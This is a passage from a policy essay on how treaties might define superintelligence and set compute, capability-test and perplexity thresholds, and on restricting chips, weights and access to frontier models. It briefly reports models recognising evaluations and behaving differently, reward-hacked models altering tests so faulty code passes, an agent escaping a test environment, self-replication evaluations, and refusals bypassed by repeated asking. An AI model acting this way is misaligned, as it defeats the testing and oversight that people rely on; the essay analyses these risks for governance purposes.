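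The bill would separately ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these would include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These traits are more specific than general intelligence, but each still needs a baseline. A chemistry textbook gives some help to someone designing a chemical weapon, a poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and an agent that edits its own settings file has modified its functions. Anthropic had a similar problem with the words "significantly help" in its own threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

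Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The sponsors might accept this, since Sanders thinks it irresponsible to let companies make their current products more advanced. But if current models already have the traits, the traits do not show that the next model is any closer to superintelligence than the last one. The proposed agency could set a minimum level for each trait, and those levels would then be the real threshold. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, favours an AI agency and says a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral.

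Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The order uses a definition broad enough to include a spam filter. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that this definition, borrowed from an existing statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, for objectives set by humans.

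The new name has little to do with the technology's capabilities. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, Stanciuc reported. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, but Wiley warns that federal terminology may begin to diverge from international standards and state laws.

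That could cause confusion in a negotiation. An American official who follows the order will use "super intelligence" for any AI, while a Finnish or Chinese official may mean a machine that outperforms every human expert. An international agreement would have to list the abilities it covers, because the term alone would no longer make them clear.

### One model, several answers

Suppose an inspector applies these definitions to a leading model of late 2026, one that works as an agent and writes most of its developer's code. The answers might look like this:

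| Definition | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in the executive order | Yes, and so does a spam filter |
| The bill's precursor characteristics | Yes, if Reason is right about AI already in use |
| Aguirre's overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Arguably, depending on how much of each counts as high |
| "Competent" in Levels of AGI | Probably for written work, but it depends on the list of tasks |
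| Legg's Minimal AGI | Not yet, in Legg's view |
| 100% on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Very unlikely, since one weak ability is enough to fail |
| Hassabis's standard | No, in Hassabis's view |

These answers differ partly because the definitions set different standards and partly because the model's abilities are so uneven. In people, cognitive abilities tend to go together. Somebody who can solve difficult equations can usually also remember last week's meeting and follow a conversation in a noisy room. Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, from statistical patterns like this in human test scores. Because of these patterns, an employer can infer a good deal from a person's written exam about skills it does not test. An AI system's exam result is a much weaker guide to its other skills, since the system may be excellent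 at mathematics and unable to store a memory.

Progress is also uneven. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, and the score for mathematics rose from 4 to 10. Speed stayed at 3 and long-term memory storage at 0. Newer models have since replaced both, but there is no reason to expect every ability to reach the human level in the same year.

Suppose instead that ten abilities reach human level one after another, a year apart. A rule that requires all ten would take effect in the tenth year, when the system has probably been far better than any mathematician for most of a decade and may have been a superb hacker for nearly as long. People might reasonably call it superintelligent in most respects by then. A rule that requires only the first ability may restrict a harmless tool, as a rule about arithmetic would have restricted the pocket calculator.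 Every year in between can be argued for, and a laboratory's lawyers will prefer a later one than its rivals will.

It is also hard to say where one system ends, as when a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face. If a thousand copies of a model with a shared notebook can do work that no single copy can, an inspector who tests one copy will underestimate what the copies can do together. A developer could also divide the work among several specialised models and argue that none of them is general.

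### Drawing a line through gradual change

Laws often set workable thresholds for things that change gradually. People mature over years, but in many countries they legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday. Japan lowered its age of adulthood from 20 to 18 in 2022 without having found an exact point at which adulthood begins. Many countries also set different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol, and states might likewise set different thresholds for different AI abilities. The arbitrariness of any exact line is therefore a weak objection to an AGI threshold on its own, because the age of majority is arbitrary in the same way.

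The age of majority works because officials measure time since birth, which a certificate can prove and nobody can change, rather than maturity. Drink-driving limits are a closer comparison for AGI. Alcohol impairs some drivers more than others, so legislators set a limit on blood alcohol concentration, which a machine can measure. States might similarly use training compute, tested capabilities or perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as a proxy for AGI.

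Two differences make a threshold harder to apply to AI. First, AI developers can adapt their product to the test much more freely than a driver can alter a blood sample, and they may have billions of dollars at stake in staying just below the limit. Second, mistakes may do much more harm. When the law treats a mature seventeen-year-old as a child, the problem ends within a year, but if a treaty misses a system that escapes human control, there may be no chance to correct the definition.

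Where no number is good enough, the law can rely on judgement, as when courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable care. The EU's AI Act combines the two methods by setting a training-compute figure and letting the Commission depart from it in individual cases. This is probably the best pattern for an international rule, but it needs a decision-maker whose rulings the parties accept, and states have not given anyone that authority over AI.

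States could still use "AGI" to explain why they want an agreement, but they should tie its obligations to specific abilities that inspectors can test. The US government has taken a small step of this kind. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a June 2026 order sets up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models that reach a certain level of advanced cyber capability. Officials can apply the order without deciding whether a model is AGI.

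## Could a measurable limit stand in for AGI?

Governments that disagree about what AGI is could still agree on a measurable limit. A treaty might cover any model that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, passed a test of some dangerous ability, or predicted text better than a certain standard.

Ideally, the limit would apply to the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets such a limit for aircraft: the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At the Paris summit in 2025, experts from the AI, aviation and nuclear industries discussed whether AI could have similar limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion on the OECD's website, lists the difficulties: frontier systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a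 general-purpose system can do harm in many different ways. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds. But nobody can yet say how likely a given model is to cause a catastrophe in an hour of use, so governments have to measure something correlated with risk instead.

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest candidate to measure. The developer knows how many chips it used, how fast they ran and for how long, so it can count the operations. The EU relies on developers to do this and to notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations.

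Experts disagree about how much weight compute thresholds deserve. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements on a five-point scale in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Some liked compute thresholds because outsiders can verify them, while others thought that developers could game them and that the thresholds could quickly become ineffective. Participants widely agreed, though, that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

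The fear that compute thresholds would become ineffective now looks well founded. Developers keep finding better algorithms, data and training techniques that let them reach the same capabilities with less computation, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these gains over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose this continues, and that a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the same ability would require roughly the following:

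| When | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 880 |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

A limit fixed at 10²⁵ would stop catching this ability after about 15 months. To keep catching it, states would have to divide the limit by six every year, and by the third year they would be supervising anyone with 150 chips. They might not need to go that far, because defences improve too. But they would have to reconsider the limit constantly, and a treaty that members must ratify again after every change would be too slow.

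The rate is uncertain. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold yearly gain for developers catching up with a capability others have already reached. At that rate, the model in the example would fall below 10²⁵ in about seven months. A commenter objects that the estimate includes models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods that later developers could easily improve on. Without such models, the commenter expects the method to give results close to earlier estimates.

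In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, a well-known limit. They included some models that advanced the frontier. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that relying on 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower figure would probably cover more of its own models than of theirs, which makes the advice harder to dismiss as self-serving.

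McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Willison (2025) reproduced an earlier example, a note from a commentator whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If specialists can be wrong about this for well over a year, a foreign government is unlikely to work out a model's training compute from its performance.

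Some proposals for international agreements assume that a dangerous model needs a very large data centre. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model fits into a smaller cluster, the plan has less time to work than its designers thought. However, a reply to the post points out that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

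### Dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is closer to what people fear. Testers choose a threat, such as an attack on a hospital's network, break it into tasks, give the model the tools it would need, and count how many it completes. The result doesn't depend on whether the ability came from more chips or a better algorithm. Developers run most of these tests, but government institutes and non-profits can also run them if they have access to the model.

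The developer also usually chooses the threshold, and Anthropic's rewritten standard for biological weapons shows how easily the developer can change it. Participants in the survey were already concerned that conflicts of interest could influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them.

Independent testers would remove the conflict of interest, but they can disagree. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had "surpassed the self-replicating red line", meaning they could copy themselves without help. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it, as Bello recounts. Two teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they give it different tools, allow it a different number of attempts, or define success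 differently. Both teams work in China. If an American and a Chinese institute disagreed in the same way about a rival's model, each government would be tempted to believe the result that suited it.

Tests also become less useful as models master their hardest tasks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each one would take a human expert. A model's score, called its time horizon, is the length of task it completes at least half the time. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. A treaty limit of 40 hours would have been impossible to apply, because METR could not have distinguished a 40-hour model from a 100-hour one without many tasks that take an expert weeks.

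The required reliability also makes a large difference. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, put the time horizon of the best public models at the time at only a little over an hour if they had to succeed 80% of the time. A model that fails one attempt in five would be poor at accounting but may be excellent at hacking, because a hacker can often try again. The 50% figure is therefore probably more relevant for cyberattacks, but METR can no longer measure it well.

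The most worrying problem with capability tests is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in use. The International AI Safety Report, which Bello cites, warns that dangerous capabilities could escape detection for this reason. Testers may also fail to find the right instructions or tools. OpenAI calls its own evaluation results "a lower bound". A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, so capability tests are better for triggering precautions than for certifying that a model is safe.

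### Perplexity

A third proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by it (Pachocki, 2026).

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, such as correct solutions or working code. Perplexity in Pachocki's sense describes the model at the end of pretraining.

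To calculate it, researchers take a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, that the model did not see in training. At each position they record the probability P that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

*Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* defines perplexity as e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", or simply "loss".

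Pachocki thinks this statistic matters because most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction. A model that can predict the last line of a difficult proof has probably learned some mathematics. In his view, the later techniques mostly use what pretraining has produced.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token was 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70 to 0.68. Citing the post, 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that people do not yet have tests for those abilities.

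Perplexity has advantages over the other two measures. Better algorithms reduce it, as more chips do, so a perplexity limit would not decay as a compute limit does. It also doesn't depend on a supply of ever harder tasks. And it has shown a change that a government would want to know about. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to the figures for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

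Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, expanded this into a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers might agree, for example, to stop at 0.72 until they had demonstrated a tool that reliably revealed what their models were planning. They could then train a more capable model, down to 0.68, where they would need to demonstrate something further. The limits could also loosen as people's own abilities grew.

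This avoids the choice between a permanent ban and no limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants rules that prevent careful laboratories from falling behind.

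Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, yet the perplexity scale has no point marked "human level". Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Negotiators could agree to stop at 0.72 without knowing which capabilities they were forbidding. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score might bring a very large gain in ability.

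### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's in return, but he thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that results from different laboratories are hard to compare, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. OpenAI, for instance, uses a sample of its internal computer code. Even on the same text, the result depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/64. If one treats it as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the other splits it into three tokens, its perplexity is 4, though it predicted the word equally well.

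A fairly simple solution to this problem is to use the same text for everyone and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise expect that a reasonable third party could produce a shared dataset fairly easily.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is more damaging. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the scores that Kaplan gave to OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

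| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the capability scores come from somewhat different test configurations, but these differences are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's would have done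 very little to slow the arrival of models that reason at length.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to specific abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a review of existing experiments, found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Although OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, Radar Digital notes that measures of capability have not accelerated as much. Researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

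A limit on pretraining could also give developers a reason to pretrain smaller models and then rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially less safe. A model rewarded for results may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could also game a perplexity limit. Companies normally want low perplexity, but under a limit they would want it to be high, and it is much easier to make a model look worse than to make it better. In an extreme case, a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require auditors who can read the training code and data, and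 perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company has hidden. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict something other than the next token.

Research would also continue while the limit was in force. If efficiency improved sixfold during a one-year freeze, a company that was then allowed to proceed could immediately train a model as though it had six times as many chips. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They still support a perplexity limit as it stands, provided a reasonable third party applies it, because the world would gain time and developers could correct the limit's faults later. I think that time would be most useful if companies used it for monitoring.

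### Models that outsiders cannot measure

All three measures depend heavily on the company that built the model. Outsiders have to ask the company how much compute it used for training. They usually can't calculate the perplexity even of a public model, because customers receive the finished version rather than the one that came out of pretraining. They can test a public model's capabilities themselves, but not an unreleased model's.

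Tests of public models can miss a company's most capable systems. Anthropic's own chart includes internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. If a treaty had set a capability limit between the two, outsiders could have tested only models below the limit and would have found Anthropic in compliance. They would have learned of the breach in December only because the company chose to publish.

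A better measure does not solve this, because outsiders would still need access to the models. Kaplan proposes that outside auditors work inside laboratories and verify the figures for models that nobody else can reach. A country could require this by law, but it is far harder to arrange between rival states, and a government that hosts a secret military project has little reason to let foreign auditors in.

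### Combining the measures

Combining measures helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three measures misses 20% of dangerous models, and these misses are independent. If exceeding any one limit triggers scrutiny, fewer than 1% of dangerous models escape it, but if a model has to exceed all three, almost half do. A treaty should therefore require scrutiny of any model that exceeds at least one limit, although this will also flag more harmless models.

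In practice the mistakes would be correlated. A small model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning could stay under both the compute and perplexity limits, and if it recognised its capability tests, it might evade those too. A company could defeat every measure by concealing a model.

Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally favoured using several types of threshold for different purposes. For example, compute might be used to decide which models need a closer look, and capabilities to decide whether a company must add safeguards or stop. The survey may have made thresholds look more attractive than they are, since it had no direct question about whether they were appropriate, and some participants doubted it anyway. But this division fits what has happened since. A compute limit that is too low wastes some of the inspectors' time, which is tolerable, though the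 same limit would be a bad basis for a ban. A sudden fall in perplexity could prompt new capability tests without automatically forbidding anything.

Kaplan would replace the single perplexity limit with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026) also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance figures. These measures track the feedback loop that most worries Kaplan and Pachocki, in which AI improves AI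 faster than people can supervise it. But they are newer and less standardised than a count of operations, and two companies could easily define "research performed by AI" differently.

Even if people agreed on where to set a threshold, they would still have to decide what a company should do when it exceeds it. Most participants in the survey thought the company should disclose this publicly and inform the main parties concerned, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

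## What would it take to restrict access to advanced AI?

A company whose model crosses a threshold may have to keep it away from people who would misuse it, in addition to reporting it. Governments can try to restrict access by controlling the chips used to train and run models, the model's weights, the use of a model that stays on the company's servers, or the research knowledge needed to build another one.

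Restricting one route to advanced AI may achieve little if the others are open. A company can vet its customers, but that won't stop thieves who copy the model's weights. And if another company publishes an equally capable model, attackers can use that one instead.

### Chips

Chips are the easiest input to advanced AI to control, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters need a licence, and the rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

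These controls shut out whole countries rather than dangerous people. A cancer researcher and a military hacker in China face the same restriction, while an American criminal can rent the chips from a cloud company. Smugglers can also get around the controls by buying chips through a company in a third country, and developers can rent computers abroad. More efficient training methods also let developers do more with the chips they already have.

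In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). That month Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight system (RTHK, *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch*, 2026). Whether somebody evaded the chip controls or Moonshot managed with chips it was allowed to have, the controls did not prevent one of the best open-weight models. They may still have delayed it, and they may limit how many customers Moonshot can serve, since running a model for millions of people also takes a lot of chips.

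### Weights

A developer controls its model's weights until it publishes them or someone steals them. A closed model the size of Kimi K3 would have about 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Companies protect weights by encrypting them, limiting which employees and computers can reach them, and watching for large transfers out of the data centre. These precautions also exclude outside safety researchers who need to look inside a model.

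A thief would need computers to run the stolen model. Just holding its 2.8 terabytes in memory takes about 20 chips with 141 gigabytes each. A laptop has far too little memory, but a criminal group could rent the chips and would not have to pay for training.

### Use of a hosted model

When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can check who its customers are, monitor their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also limit access to customers it chooses, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it opened Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted users. Customers can evade these controls by lying about who they are, reselling their access, or splitting a harmful task into requests that look innocent.

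On 2 June, Trump signed an order on voluntary early access for the government, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can select those partners together with officials. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a caucus on AI, complained that it still left companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

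Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The reason given in the letter was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The department later let the company release them to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, it dropped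 it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

A government can therefore cut off a hosted model within a day or so with a single letter. But nationality is a crude way to decide whom to trust. The letter excluded the Australian government, which had received Mythos 5 only about a week earlier (Sydney Criminal Lawyers, *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way*), but did not restrict American criminals.

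The legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter, so outsiders had little more than Anthropic's description until Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it three days later. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

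In August, security ministers from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) met in Sydney. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security, but nothing in it would prevent the United States from cutting off its allies again. The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, but the communiqué does not list any.

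### Research knowledge

Knowledge is the hardest to restrict. Researchers publish it, take it with them when they change jobs, and often rediscover what a competitor has kept secret. Companies rely on confidentiality agreements, and governments can use export rules. U.S. rules may treat telling a foreign colleague about a technology as an export even if both people are in the country.

In October 2026, China published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. They include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that help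 people find software vulnerabilities. The draft distinguishes transferring a technology from providing access to a service, and leaves some services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The American letter, by contrast, treated access as an export. The two governments would have to settle this difference before they could write a joint rule.

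Knowledge also leaks through a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a better one, giving it some of the better model's abilities without needing its weights or a paper about it. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model may learn little about hacking from another model that refuses to discuss it, in which case refusals hinder developers who copy the model as well as attackers who try to use it.

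### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting access to a closed model keeps an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has the same ability. Suppose a laboratory gives vetted defenders a model in March that can find flaws in hospital software, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in July. The defenders have a four-month head start, but if hospitals need six months to install the repairs, attackers have two months to exploit flaws that the defenders already know about. Continuing to vet customers after July would protect very little.

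The defenders' head start begins when they receive the model, so a laboratory may shorten it by first keeping the model secret for two months.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the length of this head start in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 hacking tasks, the easiest suitable for a novice with a technical background and the hardest requiring more than ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it on the tasks and just under seven months before it on the networks. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are a better guide to the gap between models than to how they would perform against a well-guarded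 bank.

Other estimates use general tests, many of which Epoch AI combines into one index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks for the first publicly available closed model to reach an open-weight model's score.

| Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
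| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The shorter estimates may understate the lag, because developers can prepare a model for test questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

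The most telling result for the Commerce Department's letter came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. The department had restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, and by 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on these networks. If the letter had stayed in force, it would have kept this level of hacking ability from foreign intelligence services for less than five months. A Chinese service might have had it sooner, because Moonshot had the model before it published the weights.

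The lag can also close faster than a government expects. Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking when British and American testers examined it. Moonshot then gave it much more reinforcement learning to produce K3.1 Pro. Anyone with K3's weights and enough chips could have tried the same, so a developer that publishes a model's weights also gives others the chance to add capabilities through further training.

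How quickly the public gets these abilities depends on very few companies. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, and no other country had a better model than Ergo, the lag would roughly double from three months to six. The extra three months would be very valuable to someone repairing hospital software, but they would only delay public access, not prevent it.

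### Removing a dangerous ability

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to publish a strong model with less hacking ability. The company noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

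It then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the version Moonshot released on 81%.

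Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin, so training had added about 57 percentage points and the removal cut 9.5, or a sixth of the gain. The released model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, but that would hardly stop an attacker who can choose among many targets. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on hacking material.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro was also behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 57% for a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model. Releasing K3.1 Pro may therefore have made better hacking tools freely available, even though the model met Moonshot's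 standard. That standard also rises whenever closed models improve, so it sets no upper limit on what the company may publish.

Filtering the data is still worth doing, because it seems to have little downside and Moonshot published a comparison that other developers could repeat. Built-in refusals are weaker protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

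### What a rule between states would add

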